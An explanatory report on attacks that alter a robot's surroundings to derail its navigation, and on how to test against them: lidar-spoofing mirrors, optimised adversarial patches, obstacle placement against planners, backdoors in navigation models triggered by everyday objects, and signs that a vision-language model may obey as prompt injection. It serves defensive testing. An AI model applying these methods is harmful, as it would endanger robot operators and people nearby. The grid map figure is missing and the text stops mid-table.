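# Attacks on robot navigation through changes to the environment, and the defences tried against them

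## How a robot finds its way, and where its surroundings can mislead it

Delivery robots, hospital carts and warehouse vehicles navigate by measuring their surroundings and planning a route from the measurements. In an environmental attack, someone changes those surroundings to delay the robot, stop it or send it to the wrong place, without touching its software. The change can be a box in a doorway, a printed pattern on a cabinet, a lamp or a written sign. Editing the robot's camera images or internal map, which requires access to the robot, is called a digital perturbation. Research papers often treat the two together, but a result for one need not hold for the other.

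### From the sensors to the motors

A robot that carries parcels from a loading bay to an office at the far end of the same floor might have a map from an earlier drive, a laser scanner, a camera, and counters on its wheels. Many such robots run separate programs that each do one job and pass the result on. Nav2, the navigation package for the widely used robot software ROS 2, is a convenient example of this design. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (Macenski, Moore and colleagues, 2023) describes its parts as they stood in November 2022. The design is still in use, for example in the research vehicle in *OpenPodcar2* (2026).

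A laser scanner, or lidar, sends out pulses and computes the distance to a surface from the time each pulse takes to return, assuming that the pulse travelled in a straight line. A mirror breaks that assumption. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) set up flat mirrors so that pulses from a real car bounced off the mirror, hit a solid surface and returned the same way. The scanner registered a point behind the mirror, where there was no object, at a distance equal to the distance from scanner to mirror plus the distance from mirror to surface. The mirror tiles cost about 60 dollars, and the car's driving software (the open-source Autoware) braked for the nonexistent obstacle. A mirror at another angle deflects the pulses away from the scanner, so a traffic cone behind it goes missing from the data. The experiments used cars, but mirrors reflect a robot's lidar pulses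 the same way in a corridor.

Next, software sorts the measurements into objects and free floor. A neural network usually handles the camera images and outputs labels such as "door" or "chair", each with a position. A printed pattern stuck to a cabinet can make the network output a wrong label, or none. A robot that must find a fridge needs correct labels, but one that only has to avoid collisions can manage with the laser readings alone.

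The robot also needs to know its own position. Wheel counters and a motion sensor give a running estimate, but its errors accumulate. On a 541 m drive through a commercial building, Macenski and colleagues found that one standard method ended 4.25 m off and another 2.81 m off. A second program corrects the drift by comparing laser scans with the map. It keeps many guesses of the robot's position, moves each by the measured motion, scores each by how well the current scan would fit the map from there, and then draws a new set that favours the guesses with good scores. In many buildings this is accurate to 5 cm or better. A row of tall carts parked along a wall could spoil it, because the scan then shows a wall half a metre from where the map has one, and a wrong guess may fit best. The scoring allows for some change in the building, so a single cart probably does little.

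Everything so far feeds the cost map, a grid in which each cell carries a price for passing through it. In Nav2 a cell usually measures 5 by 5 cm and holds a number from 0 to 255, where 254 means occupied and 255 unknown. For each laser reading, the software marks the cell where the beam ended as occupied and the cells it crossed as free. It treats these readings as certain, with no probabilities attached. Then it raises the price of the floor around each obstacle:

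$$\text{cost} = 253\, e^{-\omega (d_o - r)}$$

Here $d_o$ is the distance to the obstacle, $r$ is the robot's radius and $\omega$ sets how fast the penalty for passing near the obstacle falls with distance. An attacker may therefore be able to divert the robot with a box that leaves plenty of room to pass, because the box still raises the penalty for using the passage. According to Macenski and colleagues, the usual way of clearing cells sometimes left moving obstacles on the grid in busy places after the real ones had gone, so someone who keeps wheeling a trolley across the robot's path could fill its map with false obstacles. One newer component addresses this by removing obstacles that have gone unseen for a set time, usually 10 to 30 seconds.

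The mirror's phantom also causes harm through the cost map. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) points out that a phantom can stop a vehicle even when the recognition software labels it only as "unknown", because its points still fill cells in the grid. In the paper's simulated drives without a defence, the vehicle stopped for the phantom every time, and when another car was following, that car hit it from behind.

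The global planner now picks the route from the loading bay to the office by searching for the lowest-cost chain of cells. One box in a narrow passage can force a long detour. Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, tried an obstacle at each step of the planned route, ran the planner again each time and kept the position that gave the longest detour. In a simulated warehouse this delayed the robot by 36% on average. However, their program wrote the obstacle straight into the cost map, which makes it a digital perturbation. A real box has no effect until the sensors detect it. By then the robot may have driven most of the way to the box and have to turn back, so the real delay could be larger or smaller than in the simulation.

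The local planner follows the route and steers around nearby obstacles. A common method projects a set of possible speeds and turns a short way ahead, scores each resulting arc for closeness to the route and distance from obstacles, and picks the best. Simpler planners stop instead of steering around an obstacle, then wait for a new route or for the obstacle to go away, so a chair left just past a corner is enough to delay the robot.

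Finally, the motors turn the wheels. On a wet floor or a loose mat the wheels may slip, and the counters then record distance the robot never covered. That error goes back into the position estimate.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, argues that errors in perception grow as they pass to later stages: a misread object leads to a bad plan, and the bad plan to a dangerous action. The mirror fits this description. But later stages of a modular robot can also correct or work around earlier errors. Scan matching removes wheel drift, for example, and a planner can find another route. In one of Szvoren and colleagues' small real-world layouts, the robot took almost the same time with the false obstacle as without it. A tester therefore has to check how an error affects the robot's movement before calling it a successful attack on navigation.

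### Robots with fewer stages

Some robots replace most of this chain with one neural network, trained end to end to turn camera images directly into motion. The corridor robot in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), for example, uses a network that reads a single wide-angle camera. The robot also carries a lidar, but only to trigger an emergency stop. Such a robot has no cost map that a misplaced box could distort or that an engineer could inspect after a failure. A patterned poster in the camera's view affects the steering directly. The emergency stop may keep the robot from hitting a wall, but it does not prevent a wrong turn into open space.

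Other robots follow instructions in ordinary language, such as "go towards the kitchen, and stop near the sink", a task called vision-and-language navigation (VLN). *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) divides VLN systems into hierarchical ones, where a model chooses the next waypoint and an ordinary controller drives there, and monolithic ones, where a single model does both. The paper reports tests of both kinds on a physical robot in ten scenes. The monolithic system succeeded in 61% of runs in simulation but 22% in reality, while the hierarchical one succeeded in 51% in reality. Because the monolithic system failed in 78% of real runs with nobody interfering, it would be hard to show that an attack made it fail.

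In some newer systems, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, chooses the robot's actions. A laser scanner can't read a sign on a door that tells visitors to turn back, but a vision-language model may obey it as if the robot's operator had written it. This is called environmental prompt injection. If a conventional planner carries out the model's choices, a box in the doorway can mislead the robot too.

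### Adversarial examples and printed patches

A box blocks the way for any robot. A printed pattern is different, because it works only through the errors of a particular model or family of models. The underlying idea is the adversarial example: an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, usually in a way that a person would not be misled by. Finding one is an optimisation problem:

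$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x)} L(f(x'), y)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ the correct answer, $f$ the model, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. $\mathcal{N}(x)$ is the set of altered images the attacker may use, for instance all those in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) uses the same maximisation to train models that resist attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's inner workings, computes which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, takes a small step that way and repeats. To obtain one particular wrong answer, the attacker maximises the probability of that answer instead. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access but can query the model many times to infer a direction, or compute the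 altered image on a similar model and hope that it also fools the target.

Attacks differ mostly in $\mathcal{N}(x)$. *AdvNav* (2026) separates attacks that change the scene from attacks that change the robot's own stream of images. An attack on the image stream may change every pixel, but someone standing in a corridor can change only surfaces, which is why the adversarial patch became the usual tool. A patch leaves almost the whole image alone but may contain any colours. The choice of colours matters. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four driving planners on one recorded drive, comparing a patch optimised to cause collisions with a patch of random texture, and found that the random texture left collision rates unchanged.

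A pattern computed for one photograph tends to fail in front of a moving camera. As the robot approaches, the pattern grows, tilts and changes brightness, and the printer has already shifted its colours. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by putting the variation inside the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for a pattern that works on average over a chosen range $T$ of viewing conditions:

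$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

Each $t$ is one viewing condition, such as a rotation combined with a distance and a level of light, and $t(x')$ is what the camera would record under it. $P(y^* \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer $y^*$. The second term penalises visible difference from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. At every step the program samples a batch of random conditions, computes the direction in which to change the pattern to improve the result under each, and moves the pattern in the average direction. For a solid object, $x'$ is the colouring of its surface, and the directions are computed with a differentiable renderer (software that draws the object and also computes how each surface colour affects the model's output).

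Researchers 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and photographed it 100 times from various sides. An image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. It labelled a baseball as an espresso, as intended, in 59 photographs. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) still uses the method, including changes of perspective and colour when computing its printed patches.

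Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that EOT has limits. The pattern is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range, a wider range generally needs a more conspicuous pattern, and for a wide enough range no pattern exists. Their range for the printed objects covered every rotation but only camera distances from 2.5 to 3.0 in the renderer's units. A robot that drives towards a patch from 3 m to 1 m goes through a far greater relative change in distance. A flat patch also shrinks to a line when the camera sees it from the side, which is one reason *Beyond the Patch* (2026) uses shaped objects.

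### How large a patch looks to the camera

Distance matters so much because of simple geometry. A camera that sees 90 degrees both across and up and down takes in, at distance $d$, a square of the scene that reaches $d$ to each side of the centre. The square is $2d$ wide and $2d$ high. A flat object of area $A$ that faces the camera and lies wholly in view therefore fills this share of the image:

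$$\text{share} \approx \frac{A}{4d^2}$$

A 30 cm square has an area of 0.09 m². At 3 m it fills 0.09/36, or 0.25%, of the image, and at 1 m it fills 0.09/4, or 2.25%. If the robot's software first shrinks the image to 96 by 96 pixels, the square covers about 5 by 5 pixels at 3 m and 14 by 14 at 1 m. Hardly any pattern survives at 3 m. If the square turns away from the camera by an angle $\theta$, its share of the image falls roughly in proportion to $\cos\theta$. A narrower lens makes the object look larger, and a fisheye lens needs a different formula.

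The formula can also be used to check published attacks. The corridor experiments in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* used software to add a patch that filled 25% of the network's input. With a 90-degree camera, a 30 cm square would fill that much only at a distance of 30 cm. The patch in *DRIFT* (2026), an attack on robot arms, takes up about 2% of the image from a camera on the robot's wrist. That camera is so close that a sticker 2 to 3 cm wide is enough. The 30 cm square would fill 2% of the image at a little over 1 m, so a patch that works at 2% may well be practical against a navigating robot, but only for the last metre or so of its approach.

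### Measuring success and failure

Nearly all the experiments use the same three measures. The success rate (SR) is the share of runs in which the robot reaches its goal. Success weighted by path length (SPL) is the same share, but each success counts for less the longer the robot's path was relative to the shortest possible one. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect.

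"Reaches its goal" needs a rule. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommend that a run count only if the robot itself signals that it has finished, and by default only if it is then within twice its own width of the goal. In the survey by Wang, Hu and Mu (2025), *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, a run counts when the target object is in view and within 1.5 m, which for a small robot is much more lenient. Anderson and colleagues also introduced SPL. A failed run scores 0, and a successful run scores

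$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{length of the shortest path}}{\text{length of the path the robot took}}$$

with a ceiling of 1. SPL is the average score over all runs. Suppose an attacker's boxes make every trip a third longer but the parcel always arrives. SR stays at 100%, while SPL falls from 1 to 0.75 if the robot previously took the shortest path. Now suppose the robot stands in front of a box for ten minutes until someone moves it, then drives on. Neither number changes, since SPL, as *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out, does not penalise pausing or turning on the spot. Tests of delay need a clock as well.

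Attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attacker's goal. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, the goal was to make a robot arm pick up a watch when its instruction named a toy bee, and the arm did so in 8 of 15 trials, an ASR of 53.3%. Other papers count any task failure, or any departure from the normal output, as a success, so their figures are hard to compare. In *Off the Rails*, a random texture that caused no extra collisions still had an ASR of 100% against one of the four planners.

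## Deciding which attacker to test against

A test result holds only for the kind of attacker the tester had in mind. A robot that drives past every poster without trouble may still lose half its working time if someone keeps leaving pallets in its way. A threat model describes what the assumed attacker wants, knows and can change.

### Goal, knowledge, means, limits and timing

An attacker may want to delay the robot, stop it, make it hit something or send it to a chosen place. Sending it to a chosen place is usually the hardest, because the robot has to make one particular series of errors, whereas almost any error costs time. Xiong and Jagannathan (2024), in *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations*, write such goals as conditions on the robot's path. Let $s_t$ be the robot's position at step $t$, and let $P(s)$ be negative inside some region of the floor and positive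 outside it. Then:

$$\text{reach: } P(s_t) < 0 \text{ for some } t \in [t_1, t_2] \qquad\quad \text{stay: } P(s_t) < 0 \text{ for every } t \in [t_1, t_2]$$

Diverting the robot to the loading bay is a "reach" goal, and trapping it in a side room is a "stay" goal. To waste the robot's battery, the attacker makes it reach one region, then a distant one, then the first again, in successive periods. The two researchers used these conditions to train planners to misbehave, but the conditions are also useful for testing, because anyone with a floor plan and a clock can check whether a run met them.

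An attacker may know anything from the product's name to the full model weights, with the map, the usual route and the user's instruction in between. Most papers record only access to the model, and they don't agree on the labels. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robots built on large AI models, uses four levels: none, black-box, grey-box (some internal signals) and white-box. It classes CHAI, an attack that places misleading signs in the scene, as "none". *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts anyone who can move objects near the robot as a black-box attacker. Neither scale covers knowledge of the building, though someone who blocks a corridor with a box has to know the route and nothing about any model.

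Even a person who meets the robot in a corridor may have white-box knowledge of it. If the manufacturer built the robot on a model that anyone can download, the product's name may be enough to find the weights. Some attackers also don't need to know the user's instruction. In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) used full access to the model to compute an object's appearance, and the attack still worked for instructions and paths they had not used in the computation.

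An attacker can add an object, restyle one, change the light, put up text or move around. Gong and colleagues' FlyTrap attack depends on movement. The attacker carries a patterned umbrella, which makes a drone following them come closer than it should.

A threat model without limits on the attacker is useless, because anyone with enough pallets can wall a robot in. The tester has to set the number and size of the objects the attacker may place and how noticeable they may be. Gong and colleagues rate the umbrella low on stealth and the misleading signs medium, but stealth also depends heavily on the place. A yoga ball would go unnoticed in a home gym but look odd in a hospital corridor. A usable limit specifies who might notice the objects, for example "nothing that a passing guard would remove within an hour".

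The timing of an attack matters because a robot can often plan around an obstacle that was there before it set off, but a box that appears behind a corner may force it to turn back. An attacker who stays on the scene can also watch the robot and adjust the attack. The effect can continue after the object is out of view. *VIRUS* concerns robots that search for a named object and keep a running memory of what a vision-language model reports. False information in this memory goes on disturbing later plans, so the tester should keep observing after the robot has left the spot.

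### What "physical" can mean

Researchers use "physical" for changes to the scene, signals beamed at a sensor, stickers on the camera lens and sometimes even edits to the robot's images, but only changes to the scene are environmental attacks.

Signal injection aims energy at the sensor itself. Gong and colleagues cite one experiment in which sound disturbed a camera's stabilisation hardware, which distorted the input to object detection, and another in which a laser made objects disappear from a car's lidar data at long range and high speed. The attacker needs special equipment and usually has to keep it pointed at a moving target. A mirror can have a similar effect on lidar, but it counts as a change to the scene because it only reflects the robot's own pulses and stands in the room like any other object. A projector that throws a pattern on a wall also changes the scene, while a laser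 pointed into the lens injects a signal.

A translucent sticker on the lens alters every image in the same way, wherever the robot goes. The attacker has to touch the robot once and needs nothing in the building afterwards. Locking the robots away at night helps against stickers but not against posters.

Edits to the images or the map, such as the false obstacle of Szvoren and colleagues, are digital perturbations. Li and colleagues describe another, HitM, in which the attacker intercepts the camera's data before the operating system processes it. Someone with this much access could probably cause trouble more directly, so these results are better evidence of how fragile a component is than of what a visitor can do.

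The confusion also appears in reference works. In their survey of navigation safety, Wang and colleagues classify two methods as "physical attack" that don't change the robot's surroundings. One adds the same perturbation to every camera frame, and the other is electromagnetic signal injection, which they label "adversarial light". A tester who picks a "physical" attacker from their list may therefore pick one who already controls the camera feed.

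### Ordinary objects that set off a poisoned model

Some attacks that appear to rely only on changes to the environment also depend on changes to the robot's model. For example, a robot may stop in front of a yoga ball in a hallway only because someone trained its model to stop when it sees that ball. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the ball is its trigger.

He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor*, built this attack against two agents that follow route instructions. Their triggers were a yoga ball, a wall painting and a door. They first trained the agent to choose "stop" whenever a trigger was in view, which worked 75% of the time. The agent's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, did not clearly separate pictures with the ball from pictures without it, so they retrained it to place pictures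 containing the trigger close to its representation of the word "Stop". Done alone, this moved all pictures close to "Stop", navigation success fell to 40% and the attack worked 2% of the time. Adding a second training term, which kept ordinary pictures where they had been, raised the attack's success rate to 100% and returned navigation to normal. The last training stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for reaching its goal, lowered the attack's success rate to 73%. An extra reward for stopping at the trigger brought it back to 100%.

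Ordinary performance gives almost no sign of a backdoor. One agent reached its goal in 65.9% of runs without the backdoor and in 65.2 to 66.2% with it, depending on the trigger. When the trigger was a door, the agent still navigated as well as before in the other test houses, which presumably had plenty of doors, so it seems to have learned to recognise one particular door. In the yoga-ball version of this agent, the average distance from the goal at the end of a run rose from 3.7 m to 5.9 m, but a buyer who has never seen the clean version has nothing to compare that with.

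The 100% was measured only in photographic scans of real houses, and the test program kept the agents on the correct route so that they would meet the trigger. Each object had between 52 and 117 test cases, most of them ChatGPT rewordings of a few human instructions. When the researchers instead pasted the ball at random points along 99 other routes, the agent stopped in 97% of cases.

Xiong and Jagannathan put backdoors into the route planner. Their planners use a neural network to guide a conventional search, and the trigger is a small mark on the map. The training loss combines the two aims:

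$$L = L_{\text{benign}}(M, \tau) - \lambda\, \phi\big(f(M')\big)$$

$M$ is a clean map and $\tau$ a good path through it, so the first term trains the planner to plan normally. $M'$ is the map with the trigger on it, $f(M')$ is the planner's path for that map, and $\phi$ is positive when this path meets the attacker's condition, such as "stay in this region from step 7 to step 20". The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the attacker's aim. On maps the planner had never seen, the trigger worked in at least 94% of cases, and on maps without it, paths grew by at most about 3%. Square, circular and triangular triggers worked equally well. The researchers added the trigger to the map in software, so these results don't establish whether a real object would leave the right kind of mark on a robot's own map.

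Both attacks need access to the model's supply chain, meaning its data, training or distribution. He and colleagues assume an attacker who controls all the training and then uploads the model to a site where others download it. Xiong and Jagannathan also tested a weaker attacker, who only adds false examples to the training data, and found that 5% of the data was enough. He and colleagues report a 5% figure as well, at which the attack still worked in 94 to 100% of cases, but their attacker also sets the training objectives, so the two figures are for very different attackers. The attacker may not even have to enter the building, because a photograph of a door or painting already there is enough.

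Xiong and Jagannathan tried to remove backdoors by retraining poisoned planners on clean data, but 85 to 92% of the triggers still worked. Trigger inversion, which searches for the mark that makes the planner do what the attacker wants, worked better. It recovered clear trigger patterns in the poisoned planners and none in the clean ones. However, the searcher has to know the attacker's aim, because the pattern doesn't appear when the search assumes the wrong one. Trying random objects in front of the robot is also a poor method. *BEAT* (2025), which uses a vase to make a household agent pick it up and drop it, separately measures how often the backdoor goes off with no trigger present. An attacker who keeps that rate low gives the owner few accidental warnings. Liu and colleagues conclude that good performance on normal tasks does not show that a model is trustworthy, and recommend checking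 where the data and weights came from.

An attacker could poison the training of a robot's camera network, but not that of a conventional planner like those in Nav2, which has no trained weights.

### The main attacks compared

The table places published attacks on the five axes. "Before" and "during" refer to the robot's run.

| Attack | Goal | What the attacker knows | What changes, and how much | When | Type |
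|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors (Yahia and colleagues) | Stop | The vehicle's path | Mirror tiles costing about 60 dollars | Before | Environmental |
| Restyled object (Yang and colleagues) | Early stop or a chosen path | Model weights | The appearance of one object | Before | Environmental |
| Patches on objects (in Wang and colleagues) | Navigation failure | Model weights | Colour and opacity of patches on objects | Before | Environmental |
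| Misleading signs (in Gong and colleagues) | Robot obeys the sign | Nothing about the system | Text in the scene | Before | Environmental |
| Laser at the robot (in Wang and colleagues) | Navigation errors | Black-box | A beam that adapts to the situation | During | Signal injection |
| Obstacle in the cost map (Szvoren and colleagues) | Delay | Map, planner and route | One false obstacle | After route planning | Edit to the map |
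| Same perturbation on every frame (in Wang and colleagues) | Navigation failure | Model weights | Every camera image | During | Edit to the images |
| Poisoned planner (Xiong and Jagannathan) | Trap, diversion or wasted energy | Control of training, or 5% of its data | A small mark on the map | Before delivery, then at the trigger | Backdoor |
| Poisoned instruction-follower (He and colleagues) | Stop | Control of all training | One everyday object | Before delivery, then at the trigger | Backdoor |

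For the rows that list "model weights", a tester should ask how the attacker would get them. The attack in the obstacle row is digital as published, but a real box could serve the same goal with less knowledge, since anyone can learn a robot's route by watching it.

### How the surveys sort attacks

Surveys are a less convenient source of attackers to test than they look, because they sort attacks by different things. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025) separates external causes from internal faults. This puts a box in a doorway and a break-in over the network in the same category, which hardly helps. Wang and colleagues separate attacks on the environment from attacks on the model, with the errors already mentioned. Li and colleagues sort attacks by the robot's abilities, from perception through planning to action. This helps find which component to test but is less useful for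 describing an attacker, because one person with a poster may affect several components.

Gong and colleagues sort risks by whether they enter through the AI model, the robot's own processing, the supporting services or the wider governance. They separate changes to the scene from signal attacks, a distinction testers need, but they split the environmental attacks between these layers, with misleading signs under the model and the umbrella attack under the robot.

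The most useful scheme for building a threat model is probably that of Liu and colleagues, which classifies attacks by what the attacker corrupts first. It has twelve possible entry points and a list of yes-or-no questions to go through in order. If someone tampered with the training, the attack belongs to the supply chain, even if a yoga ball triggers it later. If not, the next question is whether the sensor read the scene correctly. A sign that the robot reads correctly and wrongly obeys goes in one class, and a patch that distorts what the model sees goes in another. However, the scheme puts printed patches in the same class as lidar spoofing, though the two need quite different attackers. It also has no good place for a plain box in a doorway, because the lidar measures the box correctly, the map is accurate, and the planner is right to avoid it. The nearest class covers things like signs,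 labels and screens. The survey is about robots built on large AI models, which may explain the gap, but a tester who only works through the twelve classes could miss the box, which is the cheapest attack of all.

The surveys also don't show which attackers are common. Of the 58 attacks that Liu and colleagues collected, 29 involve perception and 10 involve meaningful content in the scene, such as signs. They warn that these counts measure research attention, not the probability of an attack. The attacks in the table are all researchers' experiments. The choice of attacker therefore has to depend on who can get near the robot and what an attack would cost them.

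### Two attackers for one warehouse

Suppose a warehouse uses driverless carts between receiving and packing. They navigate by lidar with a conventional planner, and a neural network based on a public model recognises pallets and people in camera images. The carts don't read text or take spoken instructions. Temporary staff and delivery drivers walk through the building, and the product's name is on every cart. The operator can afford to test against two attackers.

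One attacker to test against should be a temporary worker who wants to slow the carts down. This person knows the routes from watching them and may use two boxes or one pallet at a time and move them during the shift, but may not leave anything that a supervisor would find strange. Dozens of people on the site could do this today, without skill or money. The operator measures the time per trip and the number of times staff have to help a cart, since the success rate may not change.

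The other attacker should be a delivery driver who wants a cart to hit a pallet and has downloaded the public model. Before the shift, the driver hangs up one poster computed using that model. With a 90-degree camera, an A3 sheet (0.125 m²) fills at least 2% of the image only within about 1.25 m, which a cart at 1.5 m/s covers in 0.8 seconds. An A0 sheet (1 m²) does so within about 3.5 m, or 2.4 seconds. If A0 safety notices already hang in the aisles, nobody would question another one, so the size limit should be A0. The lidar stays on during the test because it may well stop the cart for a pallet that the camera misses, and the operator records the camera's errors separately from the collisions.

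The test gives this attacker the weights because, if posters computed with full knowledge fail, an attacker with the same poster and less knowledge will probably fail too, at least with the methods tried. A failed black-box attack would be weak evidence about an attacker who has the weights, which in this case anyone can get.

The operator leaves laser attacks out of the tests because the attacker would have to stand in an aisle and aim equipment at a moving cart. The report should list these attacks as untested rather than harmless. The operator can put off testing written signs until a software update gives the carts a model that can read them. For backdoors, the operator asks the manufacturer who trained the camera network, on what data, and whether the weights on the carts match the published ones. If they match, the operator still has to decide how far to trust whoever published them.

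## Testing route planning and obstacle avoidance against added or moving obstacles

A tester playing the temporary warehouse worker must decide where to leave two boxes. To choose, the tester can use a copy of the robot's planner to compute how much longer a box in any given place would make the trip.

### Where a box costs the most time

Many grid planners use A* (say "A star"), a search method that finds the cheapest chain of cells, usually without examining the whole map. It starts from the robot's cell and keeps a list of the cells it has reached. For each cell $n$ it adds two numbers:

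$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the cost of getting from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the cost from $n$ to the goal. A* always continues from the cell with the lowest $g(n) + h(n)$. If the estimate never exceeds the true cost, the first route A* completes has the lowest cost.

The floor plan below has a wall (#) across row 4, with doors in columns 4 and 7. The robot must get from S to G. It moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and each move adds 1 to the length of the route, so $h$ can be the number of columns plus the number of rows between a cell and the goal.

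A small grid map can show how an added obstacle affects route planning. The map has seven rows and seven columns, with the robot starting in the middle of row 1 and its goal in the middle of row 7. A wall crosses row 4, with one gap in the middle column and another in the rightmost column. If the robot moves one cell at a time up, down, left or right, its shortest route goes straight through the middle gap and takes 6 moves. An obstacle placed in that gap forces the robot to use the right-hand gap, which lengthens the shortest route to 12 moves. If both gaps are blocked, the robot cannot reach the goal.

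column   1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

With cells written as (column, row), the robot goes straight up from (4,1) to (4,7) in 6 moves. The search of Szvoren and colleagues, which tries one obstacle at each step of the planned route, gives these results:

| Obstacle at | Moves if the planner knows of it from the start | Moves if the robot notices it only from the next cell |
|---|---|---|
| (4,2) | 8 | 8 |
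| (4,3) | 12 | 12 |
| (4,4) | 12 | 12 |
| (4,5) | 12 | 14 |
| (4,6) | 8 | 8 |

An obstacle at (4,2) or (4,6) stands in open floor, so the robot steps around it, adding 2 moves. An obstacle in the doorway, or in the cell just before or behind it, forces the robot to use the far door, adding 6 moves, because the wall leaves no other way in or out of the doorway. The published search replaces its best position only when it finds a longer route, so it would return (4,3), the first of these three cells it checks.

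For a real box, (4,5) may be better. A robot that notices the box only on reaching the doorway has to come back out, and the trip takes 14 moves. In this layout a lidar would detect the box through the open door from the start, so the attacker would need a corner to hide it behind.

A box on a randomly chosen free cell adds only half a move on average, because 37 of the 42 possible cells are not on the route. Testers should always run this random-placement comparison, since it separates the effect of clever placement from the effect of clutter. Two boxes, one in each doorway, block every route, so the number of boxes the threat model allows determines whether the test measures how long the robot is delayed or whether it can be stopped completely.

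Szvoren and colleagues ran their search in a simulated warehouse, where a small wheeled robot drove from the centre to 23 different goals, three times with the attack and three times without. The attack program started computing when the robot started driving, and it had the obstacle in place in time in 91.3% of cases. The attack delayed the robot by an average of 36%, or 17.8 seconds. Most of the chosen positions were in narrow passages and at corners. Obstacles that appeared early in a trip tended to cause shorter delays, because the robot could switch to another route without driving back.

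They then tested the attack on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in three small layouts. The obstacle delayed the robot by 10.1 seconds (86%) in a tunnel, 1.6 seconds (10%) at a T-shaped wall and 0.2 seconds (2%) at a simple turn. The paper reports a 100% success rate in all three layouts, but the delays are more informative, because a 0.2-second delay over three runs with the attack and three without may be ordinary variation.

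The Go1's obstacle also existed only in the cost map, and an external tracking system gave the robot its exact position. With a real box, the local planner may steer the robot around it, a worker may move it, or it may disrupt scan matching. The 36% therefore measures how much delay the warehouse layout allows and does not predict the effect of a real box.

A tester can search the robot's own map for the worst places to put a box, using the box's real size and the higher penalties the planner gives to the space around it, and then test the few worst positions with a real box. Each position needs one set of runs with the box in place before the robot sets off and another in which the box appears after the robot has passed the last turning onto another route. The tester records the time per trip and repeats the runs with the same box at random points on the route.

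If the box actually blocks the only short route, a detour is the right answer, so a long delay does not by itself mean that the planner is faulty. In that case, the operator should look at the building or at how many alternative routes it offers.

### Planners that bend a curve into shape

A* chooses among cells. Many local planners instead start from a rough path and bend it, a little at a time, until its cost stops falling. The local planner on the Go1 belongs to this family, as do many planners for drones. Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, write the problem such a planner solves as:

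$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; w_d J_d(x) + w_c J_c(x, a)$$

The variable $x$ describes the path, $J_d$ grows when the path is jerky, and $J_c$ grows when the path comes close to obstacles, whose positions are $a$. The weights $w_d$ and $w_c$ set how much each term counts. Anyone who can move an obstacle can change $a$, and therefore part of the function that the planner minimises.

Some cost functions are much harder for a planner to minimise than others. The planner moves downhill on the cost as if on a landscape. In a round bowl, every downhill step leads towards the bottom, but in a long, narrow valley, most steps go from one steep side to the other and hardly advance along the floor. The condition number $\kappa$ measures this difficulty as the greatest curvature near the bottom divided by the smallest (the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives).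 With the simplest downhill method, the remaining error along the valley shrinks by a factor of about $1 - 1/\kappa$ per step, so reducing it a hundredfold takes 44 steps when $\kappa = 10$ and about 4,600 when $\kappa = 1000$. The solvers in real planners estimate the curvature and are less affected, but a planner that has to produce a new path several times a second has little time for wasted steps.

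The attacker wants to stand where $\kappa$ is largest, but cannot compute $\kappa$ without access to the planner. Vemprala and Kapoor instead use the angle by which the robot swerves when the attacker stands at $a$, which the attacker can see. They reason that if the robot swerves a lot, small changes in $a$ change the plan a lot, which suggests a badly shaped landscape. This link is plausible but unproven, and a robot also swerves sharply, for good reason, around someone standing right in front of it.

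The search for a good position goes as follows. The attacker tries some positions, notes the swerves, and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the swerve for untried positions and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The next position to try is the one with the largest expected improvement on the best so far. This procedure, Bayesian optimisation, was too slow to run against a moving robot, so the experiments used a formula that gave similar positions:

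$$\theta_a = \theta_r + 0.5\, \Delta t\, \frac{\partial \theta_r}{\partial t}$$

The angle $\theta_r$ is the robot's current direction of travel, $\Delta t$ is the time between two plans, and $\theta_a$ is the direction in which the attacker takes up position. The attacker moves to the side towards which the robot is turning, so the robot ends up between the attacker and whatever it was avoiding. A person on foot could do roughly this without a computer.

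Two drone planners, Loco and Fast, were tested against this attacker in simulation, in a space crowded with fixed obstacles. Fast ran with two different solvers. The cautious setting used a higher collision weight, $w_c$, than the default. Each result comes from 100 trials.

| Planner and solver | Setting | Reached the goal, no attacker | Reached the goal, with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, BFGS | Default | 98% | 10% |
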